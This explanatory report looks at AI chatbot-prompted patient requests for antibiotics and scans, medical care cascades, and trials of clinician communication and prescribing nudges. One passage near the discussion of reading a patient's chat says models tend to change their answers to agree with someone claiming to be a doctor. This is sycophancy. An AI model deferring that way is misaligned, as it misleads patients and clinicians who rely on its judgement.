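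Ganguli's team used Medicare claims to measure how often a test leads to a cascade, which doctors' memories can't show. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) covers people without known heart disease who had cataract surgery. Some first had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that does not make this surgery safer. In the next 90 days, 15.9% of those who had the ECG had at least one heart test, treatment or specialist visit that it might have prompted. People who had no ECG also had such care, so the researchers subtracted that group's rate. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) uses the same method for three tests at yearly check-ups of healthy people.

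| Routine test | People tested | Extra events per 100 people tested | Extra spending on follow-up per person | Price of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG before cataract surgery | 12,408 | 5 to 11 | Up to $565 | About $53 |
| ECG at a check-up | 5,421 | 6.1 | $9.62 | $23 |
| Urine test at a check-up | 7,515 | 5.4 | $7.46 | $4 |
| Thyroid test at a check-up | 6,534 | −1.0 | $0.02 | $23 |

Unneeded ECGs therefore seem to lead to between five and 11 further events per 100 people, while the thyroid test led to no extra care. If the extra tests in Sichuan led to further events at the same rate as these ECGs, the 27 additional patients tested per 1,000 would have had one to three such events in total. Scans could well lead to more, because they show more of the body.

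The cost of follow-up care is much less certain. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that care prompted by ECGs before cataract surgery costs Medicare about $35 million a year, over ten times the $3.3 million it spends on the ECGs. When ECGs were done at check-ups, the follow-up care cost less than half as much as the ECGs.

The check-up figure is probably too low because it leaves out hospital stays and the count began eight days after the visit. Events after the cataract ECGs peaked within two weeks, so the count may have missed many early ones. The cataract figure may be too high. Medicare spent $1,707 more in total over the 90 days on people who had those ECGs, and an ECG is unlikely to have caused most of the roughly $1,100 that was not for heart care. These people were probably sicker in ways the researchers could not adjust for, which could have inflated the $565 as well.

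### Who bears the harm

An unneeded antibiotic can harm people who never took it. The drug kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones, which can spread and make other people's infections harder to treat. The woman with the cough would risk the side effects but bear only a tiny share of the harm from resistance.

If the man with the sore back had a needless scan, he would bear most of the medical harm, through worry and the risks of any procedures that followed. His insurer or health service would pay most of the bill. He would also take up an appointment that another patient could have used. In *Evaluation of the German living guideline*, 88.7% of 626 GPs agreed that overuse in one part of the health system reduces capacity in another.

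Because of this difference, an antibiotic should have to meet a stricter standard than *b* > 0 to count as needed. The net benefit *b* covers only the patient, so an antibiotic with *b* slightly above zero could still do more harm than good once resistance is included. A man who understands what an MRI might lead to and pays for it himself has a reasonable claim to make that decision. The woman's claim to an antibiotic is weaker even if she pays, because other people share the risk.

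### Missed diagnoses that patients found with AI

*LLM-supported self-diagnosis and self-treatment of familial Mediterranean fever* (Pauz, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) describes a man of 34 who had had attacks of fever and severe abdominal pain since early childhood. CT and MRI scans, a gastroscopy and a colonoscopy had not explained them. In June 2025 he described his symptoms to the chatbot DeepSeek, which mostly suggested urinary, infectious and digestive causes but also listed familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease.

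He then told DeepSeek that his scans were normal, that a blood marker of inflammation was very high during attacks, and that each attack ended after about four days. The disease moved up the list with each answer until it was the leading diagnosis. A genetic test supported the diagnosis, and specialists in Hamburg later confirmed it.

The same conversation also led to risks. DeepSeek repeatedly told him to see a specialist before starting treatment, but it also discussed doses of colchicine, the usual drug. He bought some in Egypt and took it unsupervised. His attacks stopped, but his liver enzymes rose, and he had to pause the drug and restart at half the dose. DeepSeek also recommended several tests that Pauz and colleagues think a specialist would probably not have prioritised. A doctor who received the whole list would have had to pick one very good request out of several poor ones.

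Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old from Cardiff, took a chatbot's suggestion to her GP. She says she had been told for years that she was anxious or depressed or had epilepsy, according to Patient Safety Learning's *ChatGPT 'uncovered woman's rare condition' after years of misdiagnosis*. ChatGPT suggested several conditions, including hereditary spastic paraplegia, an inherited disease that causes stiffness and weakness in the legs, and genetic testing confirmed that she had this disease. Her GP would have harmed her by dismissing the suggestion as mere patient pressure.

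Other stories are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), a promotional account, describes how ChatGPT prompted Lauren Bannon to get an antibody test for a thyroid disorder. The result led to scans and a biopsy, which found thyroid cancer. She believes this cascade stopped the cancer from spreading. It may have, but some thyroid cancers never cause harm, and nobody can tell from her story whether hers would have.

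The Decoder describes a popular Reddit post in which a user credits ChatGPT with tracing a decade of symptoms to a mutation in the MTHFR gene. The user says 7% to 12% of people have this mutation. At that rate, about one in ten people with any unexplained illness would have it by coincidence, so finding it is very weak evidence that it caused the symptoms.

People are also more likely to publicise a chatbot's success than an unhelpful suggestion, so we can't tell from these stories how often AI-backed requests are right. Some failures are serious. Scientific American reports that a 75-year-old man in Seattle died of a treatable leukaemia after he reportedly refused treatment because AI-generated evidence wrongly suggested that he had a rare complication.

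Both patients with confirmed genetic diagnoses had been ill for years, and their doctors had already ruled out, or wrongly settled on, more common explanations. For people like them, *p* for a rare disease is much higher than it is for the general public. The man whose back has ached for two weeks has no such history, and most backaches like his have an ordinary cause.

### Telling useful requests from harmful ones

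Kim, Parkhouse and Leung (2026), in *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, studied 291 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for a health problem. One user sent their care team a list of tests from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the team ordered them. Several AI systems suggested the same diagnosis to another user, but clinicians thought it too rare to test for. Other users got tests on their own. Kim and colleagues did not assess whether the AI was right, so the posts don't show whether the first user's tests were unnecessary or whether the second user should have been tested.

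To judge whether extra care was unneeded or harmful, researchers would need to know what the patient asked for, what the clinician knew at the time, and what later happened both to patients who were tested and to those who were refused. Existing data on refusals are especially poor. *Overuse of medical imaging and effects of payer-provider integration* notes that researchers often judge more than 30% of imaging to be low-value and observe underuse much less often. Underuse may be rarer, but it is also harder to detect because scans that were never ordered don't appear in insurance claims.

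To avoid hindsight bias, experts could judge each request from the notes without seeing the test result. They would also not be told that the patient had consulted AI. Researchers could then follow all the patients for a year or more. If patients who were refused a test later turned out to have the disease about as often as those who were tested, doctors were not separating the useful requests from the rest.

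A randomised trial could also measure how much the extra tests found:

yield of the extra tests = extra diagnoses ÷ extra tests.

The average yield of all tests would not show whether the extra tests were useful, because it could stay high even if none of them were. A trial that could show this would have to be large. If one test in ten normally finds something that changes treatment, and the extra tests did so at the same rate, the 27 extra patients tested per 1,000 in Sichuan would have had about three such findings. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 50,000 patients in each group, compared with fewer than 6,000 in Sichuan.

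## Which ways of talking with patients about antibiotics suit requests backed by AI?

A GP who decides against an antibiotic or a scan has to explain the decision in a way the patient can accept. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this for antibiotics, and some cut prescribing sharply. Requests backed by AI may be harder to handle than the requests in those trials, because the patient may want a test instead of a drug and may have a written argument for it on their phone.

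### Communication training

The largest effect comes from a Dutch trial. Cals, Butler and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of point of care testing for C reactive protein*, randomly divided 20 general practices into four groups. GPs in the first group learned communication skills, those in the second got a device for a quick blood test that helps rule out pneumonia, those in the third got both, and those in the fourth carried on as usual. Over two winters, the 40 GPs recruited 431 adults with a cough and other signs of a chest infection.

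The GPs attended a short workshop and reviewed transcripts of one another's consultations with simulated patients. They practised 11 tasks, including asking what the patient feared, asking what the patient thought of antibiotics, and explaining how long such a cough usually lasts. Afterwards, 66% of the trained GPs' patients remembered their doctor doing at least three of four such tasks, compared with 19% of the other patients.

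Workshops are hard to provide for every GP in a country, so the GRACE INTRO trial, which involved 246 practices in six European countries, taught similar skills online. *Effects of internet-based training on antibiotic prescribing rates for acute respiratory-tract infections* (Little, Stuart and colleagues, 2013) reports the trial, and *Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections 12 Months After Communication and CRP Training* (Little, Stuart and colleagues, 2019) reports a later follow-up of most of those practices. The table shows the share of patients who got an antibiotic in each trial.

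| What the GPs received | Dutch trial | GRACE INTRO, 3 months | GRACE INTRO, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 58% | 51% |
| Communication training | 33% | 41% | 40% |
| Quick blood test | 39% | 35% | 43% |
| Both | 23% | 32% | 45% |

Patients in the Dutch trial recovered equally fast in all four groups and were about equally satisfied. In GRACE INTRO, patients of GPs with communication training had moderately bad symptoms for six days instead of five, a small drawback compared with the benefit of avoiding so many antibiotics.

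Little and colleagues concluded that the effect of communication training lasts. The second row of the table supports this, but the last row doesn't. GPs who received both kinds of training had learned the same communication skills as those with communication training alone, yet their prescribing rose by 13 points between the two checks and ended up higher. The two checks are hard to compare, though, because patients in the later one had more colds and sore throats.

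Smaller studies also favour the training. In Barcelona, *Effects of C-reactive protein rapid testing and communication skills training* found that 34% of patients took antibiotics when their clinicians had learned these skills, compared with 57% under usual care, although the pandemic cut the trial short at 233 patients. A German study, *Communication training and the prescribing pattern of antibiotic prescription*, estimated a fall of about 6.5 percentage points, but its comparison group was not randomly assigned.

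The DART trial does not clearly show that communication training reduces antibiotic prescribing. In the trial, reported in *Reducing Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care for Respiratory Illness* (Kronman, Gerber and colleagues, 2020), 57 clinicians at American children's practices received online lessons in how to talk to parents and reports on their own prescribing. The chance that a child with a respiratory infection got an antibiotic fell by 7%, and for viral infections it fell by 40%. But prescribing fell by a similar amount among the 16 clinicians who skipped some or all of the lessons, so the reports may account for most of the reduction.

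Communication training probably succeeds partly because GPs who ask what patients want can stop prescribing to those who never wanted antibiotics. This does not help with an AI-backed request like that of the woman with the cough, who has already said that she wants an antibiotic. Training can help there only by making it easier for the GP to refuse. In the earlier worked example, refusing her takes the GP five minutes, and training would have to cut that by at least one minute.

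### The same approach to scans and tests

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led two trials of similar training aimed at tests rather than antibiotics, and neither reduced testing. The first, published in 2016, is closer to the situation of an AI-backed request than any of the antibiotic trials, because every patient in it asked outright for a test they didn't need.

In a trial with 61 doctors, coaches posed as patients and asked for low-value tests. Half of the doctors got feedback from a coach on how well they had responded, and discussed six ways of handling such a request. The others got an email with guidelines on when the test is useful. Coaches then made 155 more visits, asking for a low-value test each time. According to PCORI, the American research institute that funded the trial, doctors ordered the test in about one visit in four, whether or not they had received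 feedback. They also ordered as many low-value tests for their real patients as before.

With only 155 visits, the difference between the two groups could be off by about 14 percentage points either way. The trial could easily have missed a reduction of a third, and possibly even one of a half. The doctors also worked at the same two clinics, so those who were coached may have passed on what they learned to the others. But the results show no sign of a benefit, and the coaches who gave feedback were more satisfied with their visits. The training may have made visits more pleasant without changing their outcome.

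In the second, much larger trial, *Standardized Patient Communication and Low-Value Spinal Imaging* (Fenton, Cipri and colleagues, 2024), instructors visited 25 clinicians three times each, playing patients with ordinary back pain. They taught the clinicians to build trust, show empathy, and then give a hopeful explanation of why the patient could wait without a scan. Over the following year and a half, 15.7% of these clinicians' back pain patients had their lower back scanned or X-rayed within 90 days, compared with 17.3% of the patients of 28 clinicians who had no training. The trained group had a slightly lower rate before the training, and after adjustment the estimated effect was zero. At the optimistic end of the margin of error, the training would have prevented about four scans per 100 patients, a smaller proportional cut than GRACE INTRO achieved for antibiotics.

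The clinicians may have had little left to learn. Some months into the trial, an instructor played a patient with both groups, and trained and untrained clinicians scored equally well on advising the patient to wait (4.4 out of 5). The trained clinicians showed considerably more empathy, though they knew who the visitor was. If they showed real patients the same empathy, it did not prevent scans.

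This trial counted every patient with back pain, many of whom presumably never asked for a scan. If one in ten did ask, and the training halved the share of requests that succeeded from 50% to 25%, scans would fall by only 2.5 percentage points overall, which the trial might well have missed. The first trial avoided this problem because every visit included a request, but it was too small to be conclusive. Together, the two trials make it unlikely that a few coaching sessions would greatly reduce unneeded scans. Fenton and colleagues also cite a review of eight trials that reached a similar conclusion about educating clinicians.

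The contrast with antibiotics comes partly from different starting points. The Dutch GPs with no training prescribed to two thirds of their patients, so many prescriptions were easy to avoid. Fenton's doctors already refused three requests in four, and the patients whose requests they granted may have been the hardest to dissuade. Refusing a scan also leaves the patient not knowing what is wrong, which is harder to accept than hearing that a cough will pass.

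### Going through a booklet

Clinicians can show patients a booklet, which patients can take home instead of a prescription. In *Effect of using an interactive booklet about childhood respiratory tract infections* (2009), clinicians at 61 practices in Wales and England saw 558 children. Clinicians trained to use the booklet prescribed antibiotics to 19.5% of the children they saw, compared with 40.8% for the other clinicians. Parents in the two groups were about equally satisfied, and fewer parents in the booklet group said they would see a doctor the next time their child had a similar illness.

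The main aim was to reduce return visits for the same illness. The return rate was 12.9% with the booklet and 16.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is still useful because a GP might fear that parents who leave without antibiotics will be back within days, and there was no sign of that.

The clinician has to use the booklet during the visit. Francis, Hood and colleagues (2008) suggested in their plan for the trial, *The effect of using an interactive booklet on childhood respiratory tract infections*, that discussing the information with parents might make it more effective than simply providing it. The clinicians who used the booklet therefore also had some training in how to discuss it, so the trial can't separate the booklet's effect from the training's. Outside a trial, many clinicians may not use the booklet. By the end of GRACE INTRO's first year, GPs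 who had free booklets were using them with only 16% to 24% of patients.

There is less evidence for written information about back scans. *Interventions to improve the quality of low back pain care in emergency departments*, a review, includes an Australian study in which a hospital displayed the harms of unneeded scans on waiting-room screens and gave patients a leaflet. Staff ordered imaging for 25% of these patients with back pain, compared with 29% of those who saw the usual screens. The study was too small to show whether the difference was real, and it tested the weaker method, since nobody had to go through the leaflet with the patient. Fenton and colleagues cite an older American trial in which education seemed to reassure patients that they could safely go without imaging.

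A patient with a chatbot may be less impressed by a booklet than the parents in 2009 were. The booklet describes coughs in general, while the chatbot's answer mentions her age, her symptoms and the holiday she is worried about missing. She can also photograph the booklet and ask the chatbot whether it applies to her. The emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's warns that many patients treat AI as the expert and judge the clinician against it, and a printed booklet alone is unlikely to outweigh the chatbot's answer. It may be more persuasive if the GP writes the examination findings on it, such as "chest clear, no fever".

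### Sharing the decision

In shared decision-making, the clinician explains what each option would probably do for the patient, and the two choose together. The Dutch communication training drew on this approach, so its results are partly evidence for it. Decision aids also set out the options for patients. *General Practitioner Antimicrobial Stewardship Programme Study (GAPS)*, the plan for an Australian trial, lists them among the measures that earlier research had found to reduce antibiotic prescribing.

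Discussing the expected benefit suits requests for cough antibiotics because that benefit is small. According to *Evaluation of a web-based intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing for LRTI*, antibiotics shorten a chesty cough that lasts three to four weeks by less than a day on average. Many people who hear this will decide that the tablets are not worth an upset stomach.

The case for an early back scan is no stronger than the case for antibiotics, but the facts are harder to explain. The GP has to cover false alarms and the further tests and treatment they can lead to, and the patient may not have heard about either from a chatbot. The chatbot in the Sichuan trial, for example, rarely gave warnings about tests. A chatbot may therefore list the options, which is the first half of shared decision-making, and leave the doctor to explain the drawbacks.

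A clinician who offers a choice also has to accept the answer. If the man with the sore back listens to all this and still wants the scan, the GP has shared the decision properly, and he gets a scan she thinks he doesn't need. An unnecessary scan he pays for himself is easier to accept than an unnecessary antibiotic, because of the harm from resistance. Shared decision-making should make the remaining requests better informed, but it may not make them much rarer.

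### Delayed prescriptions and delayed scans

A delayed prescription is one the patient uses only if they get worse or don't improve within a set number of days. The GP doesn't have to refuse, and the patient doesn't have to trust her prediction that the cough will clear up, because they can see for themselves. It also addresses the GP's fear of having missed something. In the terms used earlier, it reduces nearly every part of *r*.

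Cals and colleagues note that delayed prescribing has also greatly reduced antibiotic use, but that the largest trial for chest infections excluded patients whose history suggested pneumonia. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the patients GPs find hardest to send away with nothing.

The method can also backfire. Let *s* be the share of patients who would otherwise have got an antibiotic straight away, and *f* the share who end up using the delayed prescription. Delaying reduces antibiotic use only when

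*s* > *f*.

If a third of patients use a delayed prescription, giving one to 30 people who would otherwise have left with antibiotics prevents 20 courses, but giving one to 30 people who would have been content without antibiotics adds ten. GPs should therefore keep delayed prescriptions for patients who would be hard to refuse. *Converting habits of antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections*, the plan for a German trial, recommends them for the rare cases that a good conversation has not resolved. A patient who brings a written case for an antibiotic and still wants it after the GP's explanation fits that description well.

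Of the methods used for antibiotics, this one seems the most likely to work for scans. Most back pain, like most coughs, improves within weeks, so a GP could agree to order an MRI on a set date if the pain has not eased by then. This can work even if the chatbot's argument is right, because the man can believe it and still agree to wait a month.

Some evidence supports delaying tests. Fenton and colleagues describe a Dutch randomised trial in which doctors postponed blood tests for patients with unexplained symptoms. Postponing the tests reduced testing, and patients found the wait acceptable. Fenton and colleagues also cite a study of visits in which patients asked for low-value tests. Doctors who advised waiting were about 40% less likely to order the test. This second result is much less informative than it sounds, because the researchers counted a doctor as advising waiting only if the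 doctor recommended against testing for the time being. That definition almost guaranteed a link with fewer tests.

Patients may also decline to wait. In *Effect of a Peer Comparison and Educational Intervention on Medical Test Conversation Quality*, one doctor said that the vast majority of patients who are offered a delay in blood tests until another visit say they want them now. A blood test takes five minutes and often costs the patient little, so patients gain little by waiting. An MRI is more trouble, and in a health system with a queue the patient has to wait for it anyway. A GP could put the patient on the waiting list today and let them cancel when they feel better. That would also be a delayed order, though many people would probably keep the appointment.

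A delayed scan needs a firmer safety rule than a delayed antibiotic. The man should know that if he loses feeling in his legs or control of his bladder, he needs an urgent scan that day, even though he agreed to wait. He can also consult his chatbot throughout the month, and its answers might remind him that most backs get better or reinforce his view each evening that his pain is unusual.

### A quick test that settles the matter

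The level of C-reactive protein (CRP) in the blood rises with inflammation. A GP can measure it from a drop of blood in about three minutes, and a low result makes pneumonia unlikely. In the Dutch trial, 69% of the patients tested had a low result. GPs with the test prescribed antibiotics to 31% of their patients at the first visit, compared with 53% for GPs without it.

The test gives the GP information about *b*, the benefit of an antibiotic, and makes it easier to refuse one because she can point to a number. Patients also seem to like it. In *'The doctors were more knowledgeable about what I had'*, which reports interviews with 56 patients in six countries, patients valued having a test alongside being examined and having the GP listen to them.

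The test's effect wears off, though, and in the Dutch trial it began to fade within a month. By day 28, 45% of patients whose GPs had the test had received an antibiotic at some point, compared with 58% of the others, so the gap had shrunk from 22 percentage points to 13. The gap from communication training hardly shrank. A low test result may not reassure a patient who is still coughing two weeks later, whereas a patient who was told the cough would last three weeks expects to be.

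A year into GRACE INTRO, GPs who had the test for free were using it with only about 6% of patients. Little and colleagues concluded that training in the test no longer worked for chest infections, while communication training still did. But the two effects were similar, with 24% fewer antibiotics after training in the test and 29% fewer after communication training, and only the second was statistically significant, narrowly. It is safer to conclude that GPs mostly stopped using the test and that most of its early advantage disappeared as they did.

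No three-minute blood test can show that the spine of the man with the sore back is fine. The closest equivalent is a careful examination, in which the GP tests the strength, feeling and reflexes in his legs and asks about his bladder. Normal findings make it much less likely that he needs an urgent scan. The examination takes only a few minutes, and a chatbot can't do it. But it doesn't give him a number or a picture, and he may see it as a substitute for a real test.

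Offering a quick CRP test makes even less sense when the patient is asking for a blood test, because it would only add another test. Cals and colleagues mention that doctors already overuse CRP machines for ordinary colds in places where the machines are common. Patients can also type the result into a chatbot. Newer models tended to recommend too much care when a case included measurements, so a slightly raised CRP could lead to more questions.

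### Reading the chat together

Doctors now get advice about AI that mostly covers how to begin the conversation. In InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), Emily Kirkpatrick, who teaches at Adelaide University, recommends asking every patient whether they have used AI. She can remember only one who mentioned it unprompted, but says people are quite open about it when she asks. The Medical Republic describes a patient with mild stomach symptoms who arrived worried about pancreatitis because ChatGPT had suggested it, but who never said where the idea came from.

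Kirkpatrick then acknowledges the patient's work, asks what they typed and why, compares the AI's answer with her own findings and Australian guidelines, and agrees a plan. David Fraile Navarro, who trained as a GP and led the AI triage study described earlier, asks patients to bring the conversation so they can look at it together. Both warn against dismissing an answer because it came from AI.

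InSight+ cites no trial of these steps, which are based on the experience of two experts. In the older trials, clinicians learned a similar approach of asking about worries and agreeing a plan. The Dutch GPs' prescribing halved, but Fenton's clinicians ordered as many scans as before. The advice is therefore probably more useful for antibiotics than for tests.

Reading the chat shows the GP what the patient left out, which was not part of either trial. If the man asked only whether a slipped disc could be pressing on a nerve, she can point out that the chatbot was missing the fact that his legs are strong, so its answer didn't fit his case. She doesn't have to tell him that the chatbot was wrong, and it is easier for him to accept that better information would change the answer than that he was foolish to believe it.

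The doctor and her patient could go further and type her findings into the chat. The chatbot would probably agree with her, which he might find reassuring, but this would be poor evidence that she is right because models are more likely to change their answers to agree with someone who claims to be a doctor. Checking her findings this way would also teach him to let the chatbot decide who is right, which could go badly the next time it disagrees with her.

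All of this takes time. Suppose reading the woman's chat takes one minute and prevents any disagreement or risk of a poor rating. The GP's burden of refusing then falls from five minutes to four, which is just enough for her to refuse an antibiotic with *b* = −4. If a long chat takes two minutes to read, the burden is five minutes again. A GP will get most of the benefit by skimming for the patient's question and ignoring most of the answer.

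### Two replies

The woman with the cough asks for an antibiotic and says she has read about bronchitis. The GP asks whether she looked it up with AI. She holds out her phone, and the GP reads in the AI's answer that doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics for bronchitis. She had asked which antibiotic is best for bronchitis and had not mentioned that she has no fever and no trouble breathing.

The GP asks what worried her most, and she says pneumonia, which her aunt once had. The GP listens to her chest and then says, "I can't hear any sign of pneumonia, and you have no fever. It's probably bronchitis, as you thought. On average, an antibiotic would shorten it by less than a day, and it could upset your stomach. You may well be coughing for another two or three weeks. That's normal, but come back if you get a fever, feel breathless or cough up blood."

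The GP has agreed with part of the chatbot's answer without giving anything up, and has addressed the aunt's pneumonia, which the request had not mentioned. If the woman still wants the antibiotic, the GP can write a delayed prescription for her to use if she is no better after a week. A GP with a CRP machine could offer that test first.

A man with a sore back wants an MRI, and his chatbot has written a polite request for one. The GP examines his legs before discussing the scan so that she can give him information the chatbot didn't have. "Your strength, feeling and reflexes are all normal, so I don't think anything is pressing badly on a nerve. A scan today probably wouldn't change what we do, and it might show something harmless that we'd then have to follow up. Let's book a visit in four weeks and decide about the scan then if you're no better. If your legs go numb or weak, or you have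 trouble with your bladder, you need to go to hospital the same day rather than wait to see me."

The patient may still be disappointed to leave with a follow-up date instead of an answer. But the clinician has to be willing to reconsider the scan on that date, because his back will have hurt for six weeks by then, and a scan that wasn't needed in the second week may be reasonable in the seventh.

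## Which measures aimed at prescribers, clinics and the public carry over?

Even a GP who talks well with patients decides alone and in a hurry. Health services have tried to make it easier for doctors to refuse antibiotics by changing what happens before or after the visit, using posters, letters, pop-up questions and advertising campaigns.

Some of these measures lower *r*, the burden of refusing, by preparing patients for a refusal. Others make it slightly unpleasant to agree. If *k* is the cost to the clinician of agreeing, she provides the care when

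*b* + *r* > *k*.

In the worked example of the woman with a cough, *b* + *r* was 1, so the GP would refuse if *k*, the extra trouble of prescribing, felt like more than a minute. Adding this trouble should work just as well when a chatbot prompted the request, because *k* doesn't depend on where the patient got the idea. The difficulty is making *k* apply only to care that patients don't need.

### A signed promise on the wall

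Meeker, Knight and colleagues (2014), in *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing*, asked seven clinicians in Los Angeles to sign a poster-sized letter and display it with their photographs in their examination rooms for 12 weeks. In the letter, the clinicians explained that antibiotics don't cure viral infections and promised to avoid prescribing them when the drugs would probably do more harm than good. Seven other clinicians worked as usual.

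Among patients whose infections didn't call for antibiotics, the share who got them fell from 43.5% to 33.7% in rooms with posters and rose from 42.8% to 52.7% in rooms without them. Meeker and colleagues put the effect at 19.7 percentage points, half of which comes from the rise in the comparison group. Counting that rise is reasonable, since both groups were working through the same flu season. But each group had only seven clinicians, so one or two of them could have produced much of the difference, and the margin of error runs from 6 to 33 points.

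Sallis, Bondaronek and colleagues (2020) tested commitment posters in England in *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice*. The posters had no effect on prescribing, according to *French general practitioners’ and patients’ acceptability of a public commitment charter*. The French interviews suggest one reason why a poster might fail. Few GPs felt bound by a charter that hung in the waiting room, where they could forget about it and patients didn't always read it. The Los Angeles posters hung where the clinician made the decision, which may matter, but it is at least as likely that the small first trial overstated the effect.

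Meeker and colleagues suggest that clinicians want to keep a public promise, which would raise *k*. The poster may also lower *r*, either because patients who read it expect antibiotics less or because clinicians assume they do. A poster is unlikely to change the expectations of a woman who decided at home with her chatbot that she needs an antibiotic. But her GP can point to it, and she may mind a refusal less if it is clear that the GP made the same promise to all patients.

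Doctors' promises have done less to reduce scans. The review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* describes a study in which doctors committed in advance to avoiding low-value scans for back pain and got a paper reminder at the visit. Scans fell slightly, but the effect did not last beyond three months. A poster about scans would cost a clinic almost nothing but would probably have little effect.

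### Having to give a reason

Another way to raise *k* is accountable justification, in which a doctor who orders an antibiotic for a cold sees an alert that summarises the guideline and asks for a reason. Other clinicians can read her answer in the patient's record. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* explains that if she gives no reason, the record will state that she gave no justification. If she cancels the order, she doesn't have to write anything.

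Meeker's group tested justification in a larger trial, published in 2016, with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The trial also tested a monthly email comparing a clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues who had the lowest rates (peer comparison), and a list of treatments to use in place of antibiotics. Some clinicians got more than one of these measures. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group, but significantly further with justification and with peer comparison. The list of alternatives made no clear difference.

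The researchers then stopped all the interventions and tracked prescribing for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing.

| Measure during the trial | When it stopped | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
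| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from about eight points to less than two. Only the peer comparison group was still significantly better than the control group after a year. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the alerts disappeared, whereas the emails may have led them to think of themselves as careful prescribers. This modestly favours peer comparison, though a clinic can also leave the alerts on.

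The improvement in the control group may be just as important. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a pilot of the same three measures, reported that antibiotic prescribing for infections that didn't need it fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year, but none of the measures was significantly linked to the fall. All the clinicians in the pilot had taken a short course and agreed to take part in a study of their prescribing. Knowing that their prescriptions were being counted may explain a good part of the fall.

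Written justification should be fairly easy to extend to tests, because it doesn't involve comparing doctors. But a patient making an AI-backed request already has a reason to give. The GP who sees the man with the sore back could copy "possible nerve compression" from the patient's phone into the form and order the MRI. The form should therefore ask for findings that only an examination can supply, such as the strength and feeling in his legs. A patient with real signs of nerve damage would meet this requirement at once. The form should not accept "patient request" as a reason, because then pressure from the patient would be enough to justify the test.

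### A letter from the Chief Medical Officer

In *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (2016), Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues tested a much cheaper form of peer comparison on a national scale. They picked 1,581 English practices whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top fifth for their area, leaving out a few with extreme rates. In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to every GP in half of these practices, telling them that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of nearby practices. The letter suggested giving advice on self-care, offering delayed prescriptions and discussing the problem with colleagues, and it came with a leaflet to use with patients.

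Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed 127.0 antibiotics per 1,000 people at practices that got the letter, compared with 131.3 at the others, a reduction of 3.3%. Hallsworth and colleagues estimate that the letters prevented about 73,000 prescriptions, or a little under one a week for each of the 3,227 GPs who received a letter. The change per GP is small, but it is an excellent result for a letter, and *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices* reports that the highest prescribers now get one every year.

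The trial can't show whether patients needed the antibiotics they didn't get, because the national data record what pharmacies dispensed but not why. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Reminder letters sent to GP practices cut antibiotic prescribing by 3.3%* quotes a warning that some doctors prescribe more just because of the patients they have. Hallsworth and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but patients at a practice in an old mining town may still have more lung disease than those at neighbouring practices.

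Reported effects are larger for more intensive programmes. *Antimicrobial tele-stewardship strategies and their application to the rural outpatient setting* describes a programme that cut inappropriate prescribing by 14.9 percentage points at three rural American urgent-care clinics. Peer comparison was a major part of that programme. In the DART trial, too, reports on clinicians' own prescribing may have mattered more than the communication lessons.

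### What a fair comparison needs

Peer comparison needs an act that someone can count and a standard that doctors accept. Prescribing antibiotics for colds meets both conditions because doctors see many colds, the prescriptions are recorded, and almost none of these colds should be treated with antibiotics.

Scans are harder to count fairly because each doctor orders so few. Suppose a GP sees 400 patients with colds and coughs in a year, and 50 with new back pain. If she is exactly average, and the average doctor prescribes antibiotics to 40% of the first group and scans a sixth of the second, chance alone would usually leave her with:

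- between about 140 and 180 antibiotic prescriptions
- between about 3 and 13 scans

A GP who ordered 13 scans would look reckless next to one who ordered three, although the two might practise in the same way. She would be right to ignore a letter saying she orders too many. A health service could avoid this problem by pooling several years of data or comparing whole clinics, but each doctor would then feel less responsible for the result.

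The standard is a bigger problem, because insurance claims often leave out the details, such as numb legs, that decide whether a scan was needed. Doctors can also appear to meet a standard by changing the diagnosis, for instance by recording a cold as sinusitis. Meeker and colleagues checked for this in their poster trial and found no sign of it, but doctors would be more tempted to do it if their ranking depended on the diagnosis they recorded.

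Counting is harder still when chatbots prompt the requests, because the requests vary so much. One patient wants a tilt table test, another a blood gas, and a third several hormone tests. No doctor orders any of these often enough for a comparison to mean much. Counting all tests together would give larger numbers, but nobody knows what the right total is, and doctors with sicker patients would look worst.

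Peer comparison is most promising for a few common tests with clear guidelines, such as scans in the first six weeks of back pain when there are no warning signs, or ECGs before cataract surgery. It would do little about the many unusual tests that a chatbot may suggest.

### Campaigns aimed at the public

Hallsworth and colleagues also tested, in the same English practices, whether discouraging patients from seeking unnecessary antibiotics would reduce prescribing. In December 2014 they sent posters and leaflets to a new random half of the 1,581 practices. The material warned that taking antibiotics needlessly makes them less likely to work when people do need them, and the delivery company photographed it on display. Over the following months there was no detectable difference between practices with the posters, which dispensed 135.0 antibiotics per 1,000 people, and the others, which dispensed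 134.0.

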